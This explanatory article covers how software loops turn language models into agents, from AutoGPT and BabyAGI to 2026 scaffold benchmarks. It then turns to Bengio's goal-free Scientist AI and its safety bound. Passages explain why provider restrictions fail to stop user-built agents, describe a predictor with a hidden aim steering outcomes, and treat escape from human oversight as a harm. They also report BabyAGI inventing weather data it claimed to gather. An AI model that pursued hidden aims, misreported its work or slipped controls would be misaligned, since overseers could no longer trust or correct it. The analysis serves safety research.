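# Keeping AI Models Out of Agent Scaffolds: How Software Loops Create Agents and Whether API Access Can Be Controlled

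## Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that takes text and produces a continuation or an answer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar as chatbots, which answer a person's question and then do nothing until the person types again. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again. A language model is not an agent by itself, but it can become the main part of one if someone places it in a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and returns the result. Developers call the program a scaffold or harness, and the cycle an agentic loop. A simple scaffold takes little skill to write, and its author needs no connection with the company that trained the model, so that company does not alone decide whether the model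 becomes part of an agent.

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan four days in Lisbon gets a page of text suggesting a flight, an area to stay in and some museums. That person then looks up fares, picks a hotel and enters a card number. The same person could instead give the request to a scaffold, along with a budget and card details. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of available commands, such as running a web search, opening a page or filling in a form. The model responds with a line of text that names a search, and the scaffold runs it. An output that the scaffold treats as an instruction is a tool call. The scaffold then adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, whose next output may name a page to open. Booking the trip may take dozens of rounds, and a mistake can waste the person's money. The model produces only text in both cases, but with a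 scaffold, a program acts on that text instead of a person.

A scaffold needs a model to call. Most of the leading models run on their providers' own computers, and customers' programs reach them through an API (application programming interface), which receives each request and returns the model's output. The provider bills customers for this use and can turn a customer away or close an account. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the network behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider, so the provider can't cut off access by closing an account.

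No single test separates agents from other software. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed four traits that systems have to varying degrees: the complexity of their goals, the complexity of the environment they can cope with, how far they make and adapt their own plans, and how directly they act instead of advising a person. The report rated a personal assistant that books flights as moderately agentic. Such an assistant acts directly, but its goals and planning are modest, and the complexity of its environment depends on how its builder has connected it. It has few options if it can use only a fixed set of booking services, and many more if it can freely browse the web. Both versions could use the same model, so how agentic a system is depends partly on software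 that the model's designer may never see.

Toner and colleagues noted that nobody had designed language models to be agents. Developers built agents on them anyway, probably because the models already had much of what an agent needs: broad knowledge, the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, some ability to plan, and skill with the things people use to work on a computer, such as email and web pages.

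### Tools, oracles and agents

The idea of making an AI safe by letting it answer questions but not act predates chatbots. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined what they called an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, and concluded that even this would be hard to control. In May of the same year Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a tool would be safer. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. As he understood the existing discussions, an oracle was a confined agent with its own aims, whereas he regarded a tool as having none. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, without any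 aim that would lead it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then reports the calculation to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they can write a program that reports the calculation without carrying out the action.

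In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute under criticism, doubted that this would be as safe as it sounds. He thought a program that selects its explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs might end up steering the user. He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice, since cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that agents also have an economic advantage, because people want to reach their destination rather than get good directions to it, and a human who must approve every step slows the whole system down. On this view, people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, even if everyone agrees that tools are safer.

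Another difficulty with the separation Karnofsky relied on is that if reporting and executing are distinct steps, someone other than the original programmer can add the execution step back. Karnofsky did consider that people might launch agents in a race for power, and he thought the right response was security measures to stop them, but he didn't specify the measures. Almost eleven years later, within weeks of GPT-4's release, people who had no part in building it were adding the execution step to it.

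### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, a repository for AutoGPT (at first spelled Auto-GPT) appeared on GitHub two days later. Toran Bruce Richards, who created AutoGPT and founded the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded the program on 30 March. The user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT searched the web, saved files and called GPT-4 repeatedly without waiting for a person to prompt each step.

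Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm in Seattle, was working on something similar. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" that wrote business plans and marketing copy, and he wondered whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that a friend who saw the prototype on Twitter named it BabyAGI, a play on artificial general intelligence. Nakajima told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer. The simplified version he put on GitHub had 105 lines of code.

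That first BabyAGI kept a list of tasks, obtained a written response to each from the model and added new tasks based on the result, but it did not carry out the responses. Kahn found that by mid-April, within weeks of Nakajima publishing it, several other developers had built versions that could act on the internet, including a team from LangChain, a software toolkit for linking prompts together.

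Both programs spread fast. By about 17 April AutoGPT had 82,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like to bookmark them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that this was more than PyTorch had, a standard library for building neural networks. Trendshift's tracker page, *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, showed 188,200 stars in late November 2026, so more than two fifths of them had come within three weeks of the release. It also showed 46,800 forks, which are copies of the code that users have made under their own accounts. Installing AutoGPT took some technical skill, but AgentGPT, which three developers with day jobs launched on 8 April, ran in a web browser. Nine days later, VentureBeat reported that it had more than 280,000 users.

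People mostly used these programs for ordinary tasks. Kahn described users who ran sales prospecting with BabyAGI, and others who had AutoGPT research products or prepare podcasts. Several people had versions of the programs write, test and debug software. One user gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity. Adam Watkins, a co-founder of AgentGPT, used it to plan his itinerary while backpacking in Europe. He told VentureBeat that the demonstration version could not book the trip because it had no access to other tools or platforms. He and his colleagues intended to connect it to email, Slack and Facebook, log its actions and let the user confirm each one.

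Opinions on the results split immediately. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI called the programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", while Jim Fan, a scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, thought AutoGPT was a fun experiment and most of the impressive demonstrations were heavily cherry-picked. Fan's view was closer to what the programs could do that spring. Daniel Jeffries of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry body, estimated that AutoGPT's reasoning failed 15 to 30 per cent of the time. According to Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could*, such agents could do little beyond making lists, and the users who got accurate code out of BabyAGI needed a lot of trial and error.

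Errors of this size are worse for an agent than for a chatbot because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right nine times in ten and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a ten-step task only about one time in three. The problem remained a year later. At their workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked a newer agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. They still considered AutoGPT and BabyAGI important because these agents showed that a program that writes text may be much closer to one that acts than people had supposed. Later developments support this view, since the early agents were weak largely because of their models, and models have since improved.

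The arrangement also made responsibility hard to assign. OpenAI had trained the model and received the requests, but Richards had written the scaffold. In the notes accompanying Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, he and his contributors called it "just an experiment", disclaimed all liability and made users, who might never have read the code, solely responsible for anything they did based on its output.

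Every user of AutoGPT still depended on OpenAI, because they needed a key to its API and a way to pay for each call. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill. In the same article, the investor Nathan Benaich expected that such agents might in future run on free models as capable as GPT-4. Nakajima's repository later included instructions for running BabyAGI on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

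### What "non-agentic" means in 2026

The companies that sold chatbots soon began to build agents themselves. During 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API, which lets a customer's program describe the tools it offers and receive tool calls in a regular format. In May 2024, as Toner and colleagues recounted, Microsoft promised AI tools that would act with less human intervention, and Google previewed an agent that could return a pair of shoes by finding the receipt, filling in the form and scheduling the pickup. As of December 2026, the leading developers routinely train their models to use tools and work through long tasks, and sell them as agents, often with a scaffold already attached. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026.

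Calling a model "non-agentic" today can therefore mean different things. It may be a chat model, or a base model (one trained only to continue text, not to hold a conversation), that its provider offers without tools. GPT-4 was offered this way in March 2023, and outsiders could write the software it lacked.

The word can also describe a model that its designers have tried to build without any goals, such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act. This raises the question of whether a scaffold can also supply goals that were left out of the model itself.

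Finally, people sometimes use the word for a model that can work as an agent but whose provider restricts autonomous use through its terms of service or account limits. AutoGPT's failures in 2023 are no reason to expect such a model to fail as an agent, because its developer has already trained it for the work that GPT-4 did clumsily in AutoGPT.

In all these cases, a user who wants an agent can try to write the missing loop themselves, and several parties might be able to stop them at different points. For the trip to Lisbon, the model's provider could refuse the user an account, or could notice that the requests come from a program and block them. The provider can do neither if the user has downloaded an open-weight model. Legislators could impose duties on whoever writes or runs the scaffold, and the airline could refuse to sell a ticket to a program.

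## How a loop turns a text generator into an agent

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so a scaffold has to include in each call whatever text the model needs from earlier steps. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats memory and tools as the minimum a model needs to become an agent, and a loop as the most basic structure for using them. AutoGPT and BabyAGI built that loop in different ways, and both are simple enough to follow line by line.

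### AutoGPT

Stripped of its details, AutoGPT worked like this:

```
goal   = what the user typed
memory = empty
repeat:
    prompt  = role + goal + rules + list of commands + memory
    reply   = model(prompt)
    command = parse(reply)
    if command is "task complete": stop
    result  = run(command)
    add reply and result to memory
```

Only the line that calls `model(prompt)` involves the language model. The rest is ordinary software.

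A developer with the username stevenic published a copy of the prompt on OpenAI's forum in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The prompt opened with a role, "Story-GPT", and a goal, to write a short story about flowers. Its constraints were that short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files, and that the model should not expect help from the user. Then came twenty commands with their required arguments, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing and deleting files, running a Python program, sending a tweet, starting another GPT agent and declaring the task complete. After some advice about self-criticism and efficiency, the prompt ended with the format for the reply.

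That format was JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange labelled data. The model had to fill in its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a summary for the user under "thoughts", and one command name with its arguments under "command". AutoGPT acted only on the command, but the thoughts still mattered because a model writes its reply from left to right, so the reasoning it has already written affects the command that follows. When stevenic tried leaving out the reasoning field, problems appeared, but the criticism field seemed to make little difference.

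The program's memory also had to reach the model as text. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy made on 18 April, shows that the memory came after the date and time, introduced by a line about past events, and was followed by a request for the next command. In the first round there were no past events to report, and *Decoding Auto-GPT*, an illustrated guide to the program, shows the memory containing little more than "I was created".

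The parser then had to find the command in the reply. GPT-4 sometimes returned JSON with a missing bracket or a stray remark in front, so AutoGPT's code removed tabs, corrected common mistakes, and cut any text outside the outermost braces. If the JSON was still broken, the code asked a GPT model to fix it.

| Part of AutoGPT | What goes in | What comes out | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt builder | Goal, rules, commands, memory | One long text | The same goal in every round |
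| Language model | That text | Some reasoning and a named command | The choice of the next action |
| Parser | The model's reply | A command name and its arguments | The link between words and software |
| Command functions | The name and arguments | A web page, a saved file or an error message | Actions |
| Memory store | Replies and results | Passages for the next prompt | Memory between calls |
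| Outer loop | The end of one round | The start of another | Persistence |

### Three rounds of a harmless task

To see how the prompt behaved, stevenic did the scaffold's job by hand, sending the text to GPT-4, reading the command in the reply, adding a result and sending everything back.

In the first round GPT-4 received the prompt described above, with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. The plan in its reply was to research flowers and their meanings, think of several ideas, choose the best, write and save a draft, make a cover picture and send the story to the user by tweet. The reply ended with this command:

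```
"command": {"name": "google",
            "args": {"input": "types of flowers and their meanings"}}
```

The text for the second round contained the same instructions and goal, the search result, and the usual request for the next command. The search result paired colours of rose with meanings, matching white with purity, yellow with jealousy and dark crimson with mourning. The model's reply began "I have learned some types of flowers and their meanings" and gave the command `start_agent`, which opens a separate conversation with another GPT model. The first model also wrote the prompt for that conversation, which asked for a one-sentence summary of a story about flowers. AutoGPT would have passed on only this prompt, so the second model would never have seen the list of meanings. The developer added a field for notes to the command and ran the round again. The second model wrote about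 a woman who remembers her first love in a garden of white roses.

Some rounds later, the text held eight story ideas and a score for each, produced by another helper. GPT-4 returned a Python program that listed the ideas and their scores and picked the highest. As stevenic pointed out, this only made a guess look like a calculation. When the prompt included a new command, `make_choice`, the model directly chose the idea about a botanist who discovers a rare orchid in the Amazon, which had also had the top score in the program.

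The project continued past a single answer only because a person kept sending the model the goal and the latest results. A program normally does this.

### BabyAGI

AutoGPT left the model to decide on each next step within one large prompt, while BabyAGI split the work on its task list among separate calls:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task    = take the first item from tasks
    context = look up earlier tasks in the store
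    result  = model("do this task", objective, context, task)
    save task and result in the store
    new     = model("create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks   = model("reorder these tasks", objective, tasks + new)
```

The prompts reproduced in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* were short. The execution prompt contained the objective, some earlier tasks and the current task, and the model answered in free text. The creation prompt contained that answer, the description of the completed task and the list of unfinished tasks, with an instruction to create new tasks that didn't overlap with the unfinished ones. The last prompt contained an instruction to return the whole list in a sensible order without removing anything. The scaffold split each of the two returned lists into lines and put the lines in its queue, so it only had to parse numbered lists.

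BabyAGI used a vector database for memory, which stores each text with a list of numbers representing its meaning so that it can find entries similar to a query. The program had no rule for deciding that the objective was met. Nakajima's notes to *babyagi* (2023) described it as an infinite loop and warned that running it continuously could lead to heavy API use.

LangChain's guide shows a three-round run whose objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco. The first task was to make a to-do list, and the model returned four items, which the other two calls turned into five tasks. The second task was to gather the day's temperatures. The model generated text saying that it had done so, with a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. In the third round, it generated text saying that it was checking current conditions, and this time gave a range of 60 to 70.

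It had no weather data. Like Nakajima's original, this version had no commands to run, so a task such as "gather data" could produce only a sentence claiming that the data had been gathered. The guide describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The figures changed because the scaffold, when it looked up earlier work for the execution prompt, retrieved the names of finished tasks but not their results, so the third-round prompt did not include the second round's forecast. The list had grown from five tasks to nine by then, and the run ended only because it was limited to three rounds. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a later page, attributes the lack of concrete results in such runs to the missing tools, and adds some.

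### Why ordinary text is enough

Neither program depended on any special feature of OpenAI's API. The pattern of writing out some reasoning, naming an action and then reading the result comes from ReAct, a prompting method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published in October 2022, eight months before OpenAI introduced function calling. A ReAct prompt contains a few worked examples, each with thoughts, actions and observations in sequence. Given a new question, the model continues the pattern by writing a thought and an action. The program then interrupts the model, performs the action, inserts the real result as the observation and lets the model continue. Without the interruption, the model would probably make up the observation itself, much as BabyAGI's weather reporter did.

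Gertler and colleagues credited ReAct with formalising the agentic loop, and *Decoding Auto-GPT* identified AutoGPT's reply format as an instance of it. OpenAI's *How to build a tool-using agent with LangChain* walks its customers through an agent based on a modified version of ReAct.

Formal tool calls shift part of the work to the provider. Because the API returns each call in a fixed form, the customer no longer has to write a parser or repair broken JSON. The model may also choose tools more reliably if the provider has trained it on that form. But the customer's program usually still runs the tool and calls the model again.

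Withholding this feature therefore makes agents less convenient to build but does not prevent them. The customer can still list commands in the prompt and search the reply for their names, as AutoGPT did, though with more errors. Restricting the model to very short answers would not prevent agents either. A program could number ten possible actions, ask which is best, and run the one matching the single digit in the reply. This works for any model that gives useful answers about what to do next, including one designed purely to predict.

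### Why the early programs mostly failed

AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop, and its users had to monitor it. A model that receives nearly the same text as before is likely to return nearly the same answer, so if the next prompt leaves out the record of a failed attempt, the model may repeat the attempt. How AutoGPT built its prompts probably made this worse. It drew on a memory store and the recent conversation, and stevenic found that each of the model's replies appeared in both, so it went into the next prompt twice. The duplicates used up scarce space and may also have encouraged repetition, since language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts.

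The programs also lost track of information they had gathered, because a prompt could hold only a few thousand words and a handful of web pages would fill it. AutoGPT had the model save notes to files, but that helped only if the model later issued the command to read the right file. The helper agents made the problem worse because each started without the results collected in the main conversation. Stevenic thought the helpers were unnecessary, since the main model could make the same decisions itself, and removing them roughly halved the number of calls.

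Better software could fix faults like these. It could do less about the model's own mistakes. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For a task of 50 steps:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 50 succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
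| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

By the same formula, the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is about 14 steps at 95 per cent reliability, 69 at 99 per cent, and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Improving from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly be noticeable in a single chatbot answer, but it lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long.

This calculation ignores an agent's ability to correct its mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty program, runs it and reads the error message can try again, losing only time. If an agent gets 95 per cent of its steps right but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 200 does lasting damage, and its chance of getting through 50 steps rises from 8 to about 78 per cent. Recovery requires some sign that a step has failed and a way to undo it. An agent may easily notice that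 it has emailed the wrong person, for example, but it cannot take the email back. Software meets both conditions more often than most work does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) noted in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, that errors in software surface quickly, whereas in long-range planning there may be nothing to check a plan against, and early errors compound through every later step.

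The steps are also not independent. A false statement that enters an agent's memory makes later steps more likely to fail, as when a run builds on invented weather data. But failures also tend to collect in the harder tasks, which raises the overall success rate for a given average reliability per step. If an agent is 99.9 per cent reliable per step on half of its tasks and 90 per cent reliable on the other half, the average is about 95 per cent. The formula would then predict that the agent finishes 8 per cent of its 50-step tasks, but it finishes 48 per cent. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of a particular agent's success rate.

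### How much of the ability comes from the scaffold

Reid and colleagues argued that a scaffold is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and that agents now in use owe much of their ability to training at the companies that make the models. Measuring either contribution requires holding the other constant. Researchers who kept the model fixed have found large differences between scaffolds.

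Gertler and colleagues' review includes several of these comparisons. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results from the original code and data, GPT-4o solved 6.7 per cent of the hard tasks under AutoGPT and 21.5 per cent under a scaffold written for that benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7 per cent with an early setup that retrieved relevant files and 28.3 per cent with an optimised scaffold called CodeR. In a test of mobile app development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 per cent with one coding scaffold and 12 per cent with another. That test had only 50 tasks, so the sixfold difference is between one success and six.

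A scaffold may also get better results just by using more computation. In another of the review's examples, a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to build a computer game that didn't work. With the same model and prompt, a scaffold that ran several agents took six hours and $200 to build a game that worked. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the arrangement of the agents and how much from the extra computation.

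Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, varied both the model and the scaffold in one experiment. He began with a general scaffold, whose code, prompts and tools were the same for every task. A small control script sent instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could write and run programs in its own workspace. The script never interpreted the task, and if Codex stopped before the end, the script prompted it to continue. Rodionov ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

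One of his tests was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions taken. On the 25 public games, Rodionov compared the general scaffold with three alternatives. The first changed one instruction. Instead of being told to "continue working until you have completed your task", Codex was told to stop and report whenever it was unsure. No human read the reports, and the script just repeated the goal and told Codex to carry on. The second kept this instruction and also took over restarting a level after a lost game. The third was a specialised scaffold from his earlier work, which organised the records by level and attempt and required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked. None of the three supplied extra rules or solutions.

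| Model and effort | General scaffold | Stop and report | Scripted restarts added | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Within the general scaffold, a better model and more effort added 62 points. Replacing the general scaffold with the specialised one added 26 points for the weakest configuration and 8 for the strongest. The smaller gain is weak evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve, because the strongest configuration had only about 10 points left to gain. The specialised scaffold removed roughly a third of the weakest configuration's shortfall and four fifths of the strongest one's. The description that Codex received already included the rule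 for restarting, but moving that rule into the control script still raised the score, so putting an instruction in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model follows it reliably.

The improvements were not consistent across tests. Rodionov also used a set of mazes, where the stop-and-report instruction helped in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the differences were small, with both gains and losses. GPT-5.5 scored lower when it was given practice mazes before the real one. On ARC-AGI-3, the higher scores always came with higher costs, nearly seven times higher for the weakest configuration with the specialised scaffold. Rodionov did not claim to have separated the effect of better organisation from that of additional reasoning, and he had only two or three complete runs for each result.

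Extra spending can't be the whole explanation, because in another test on ARC-AGI-3 the better scaffold was also cheaper to run. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). With the standard scaffold, which is the same for every provider's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted scaffold uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the adapted one. Across different levels of reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapted one.

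Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the adapted scaffold. With the standard one, it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

If a provider switches off formal tool calls, customers can imitate them in plain text, but they can't fully imitate preserved reasoning that they never see. These results suggest that withholding preserved reasoning would make some agents much worse. It wouldn't stop them, since an agent that scores 70 per cent on a test of this kind is still capable.

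### Weak and strong models in the same loop

A developer who tests a model without a scaffold, or with a poor one, learns only the minimum it can do, because the model cannot check its work, keep notes or retry. Anyone with access can add those abilities later without retraining the model or telling the developer. GPT-4's tenfold improvement on SWE-bench Lite came from changes to the software around the model, and scaffolds also change scores on safety tests. Developers who claim that a model is too weak to act as an agent should therefore name the scaffolds they tried, though someone else may still write a better one.

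Such underestimates have a limit, because a scaffold can repeat a model's choices but relies on the model to make them. More attempts help only if some are right and something can identify those. A scaffold can save a plan but can't make it sensible. GPT-4o still failed almost four in five of the hard CORE-Bench tasks with the scaffold written for them.

A small model need not be weak, and a scaffold can move some of the work into ordinary code. In the first round of its 2026 competition, ARC Prize (2026) gave first place on ARC-AGI-3 to "The Duck", an entry from the team Tufa Labs. It used a small open-weight model that treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python as it played. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using software that runs offline. These games are a narrow kind of task in which a program can track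 the state exactly, so it would be rash to expect a small model to do as well at booking a trip or running a business. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model is harmless because it is small.

Most of the change since 2023 has come from the models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave METR's figure for GPT-4 as four minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks that are largely in software and have checkable answers. It found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Part of the gain probably comes from agents noticing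 and correcting their errors, because if errors were independent, agents would now have to make some 400 times fewer of them per hour of work.

Agents score lower on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay in Ramez Naam's newsletter, uses such data to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what agents can do, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. This is a good objection to the exact number of hours, but an agent that completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks is still far more capable than AutoGPT.

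As models improve, they can also build part of their own scaffold. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a workspace where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what had happened. Gertler and colleagues reported that coding agents now generate parts of their own scaffolds. Rodionov's results show that a skilled developer can still improve on what a model devises. But a few lines of code that run whatever the model writes and send back the result can get an unskilled user much further than they could in 2023.

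## Models designed without goals, and how a scaffold can supply them

GPT-4 was convenient to put in a loop because it had learned from text that people wrote in pursuit of their own aims, and because OpenAI had trained it to do what users asked. A developer who wanted to avoid creating agents might instead try to build a model that has no aims and takes no instructions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, has worked on such a design since 2023.

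### From AI Scientists to Scientist AI

Bengio's essay *AI Scientists*, from that year, proposed an AI modeled on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The AI would produce theories to explain the available observations. Bengio argued that because it would not act, people could benefit from it without first working out how to give an AI the right goals.

He described two neural networks. The first would generate theories, and he called it the AI Scientist. The second would learn from the first how to answer questions, and he called it the AI Agent because people could use its answers to act. If a question contained a goal and the latest sensor readings, the answer could be the next action to take.

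Two years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described Scientist AI, a system that combines a generator of theories with a question-answering network, and called the whole system non-agentic. It includes the kind of component that Bengio had earlier called an agent. Calling it non-agentic makes sense only if agency requires more than the ability to give useful answers about what to do.

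In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A thermometer can only display a temperature, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour some outcomes over others and act accordingly. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They argued that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they feared, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to eliminate the goals, and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities. By their argument, one restriction should be enough, but they wanted a second as a backup.

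On this account, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is not goal-directed if its training only rewards it for matching what it observed, and neither is a language model that has only learned to predict text. But the authors noted that people can use even such a model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into its prompt, because the model then continues the text much as a person with that goal would. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) wrote that a scaffold can "easily" give a language model goals in this way. Their overview comes from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, where Bengio is scientific director.

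### Training without a stake in the outcome

The central component of LawZero's system, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a given statement is true, for example that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. It would not continue a text as a language model does.

Ordinary text is poor training data for this, because much of it is false and people often write it to get something. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a remedy called contextualization. Before training begins, software labels measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts. It rewrites everything else as a record that a certain person or organisation said something, with the place and date. "The Earth is flat" becomes the true statement that someone wrote this on a particular website. Whether the Earth is flat remains a hidden quantity that the Predictor has to infer from all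 the evidence.

If flat-Earth claims flooded the internet, a model trained on the raw text would become more inclined to repeat them, whereas the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make them. LawZero expects the Predictor to treat text in which people scheme, flatter or fight for survival the same way, as evidence about people that it has no incentive to imitate. This depends on the sorting being done well. As of July 2026, LawZero had specified what the sorting must achieve but had not presented a complete algorithm.

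A model can also pick up goals from the way its trainers reward it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who has to predict its World Cup result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. To avoid teaching the Predictor anything similar, LawZero would score it only against a fixed set of past data. Trainers would not reward, rank or select any version of it for what happened after people used its answers. LawZero calls this consequence-invariant training. It rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that led to reward. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if a user asked.

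Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, illustrated the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Any published forecast between 25 and 75 per cent sets the actual odds, so if the Predictor announces a 70 per cent chance of a rise, the chance is 70 per cent. A predictor with a hidden aim of bringing the number to 10 could forecast a likely rise whenever the number was below 10 and a likely fall whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat up and down as mirror images if the data give no reason to favour either. It cannot steer the number to 10, because any pull towards 10 would need an equal pull towards −10. The researchers pointed out that this does not rule out steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

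### The July 2026 safety bound

Training also involves chance and might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem in the July 2026 paper puts an upper limit on that probability.

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They place the Predictor behind a guardrail, a check that withholds answers it classifies as too risky. The Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail raises the odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers.

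The theorem then groups all possible predictors by their loss, the training score that measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. The ideal answers are the probabilities that follow from the data and a neutral starting point. Predictors with nearly the same loss form a band. The limit depends on two quantities:

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
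- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

At every step of training,

**probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>**

Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than *R*<sub>shell</sub> and during training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> times its starting value, so it is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed this product.

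The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. They assume that training can multiply the dangerous share by at most 100.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Highest share after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 in a million | 200 in a million | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in a million | 100 in a million | 9% |
| Low | 0.5 in a million | 50 in a million | 90% |

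Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is 2 in a million, so the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. Averaging over the bands lowers the limit to about 1 in 18,000, because training usually ends in the safest band. But if training could multiply the dangerous share by 500,000, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

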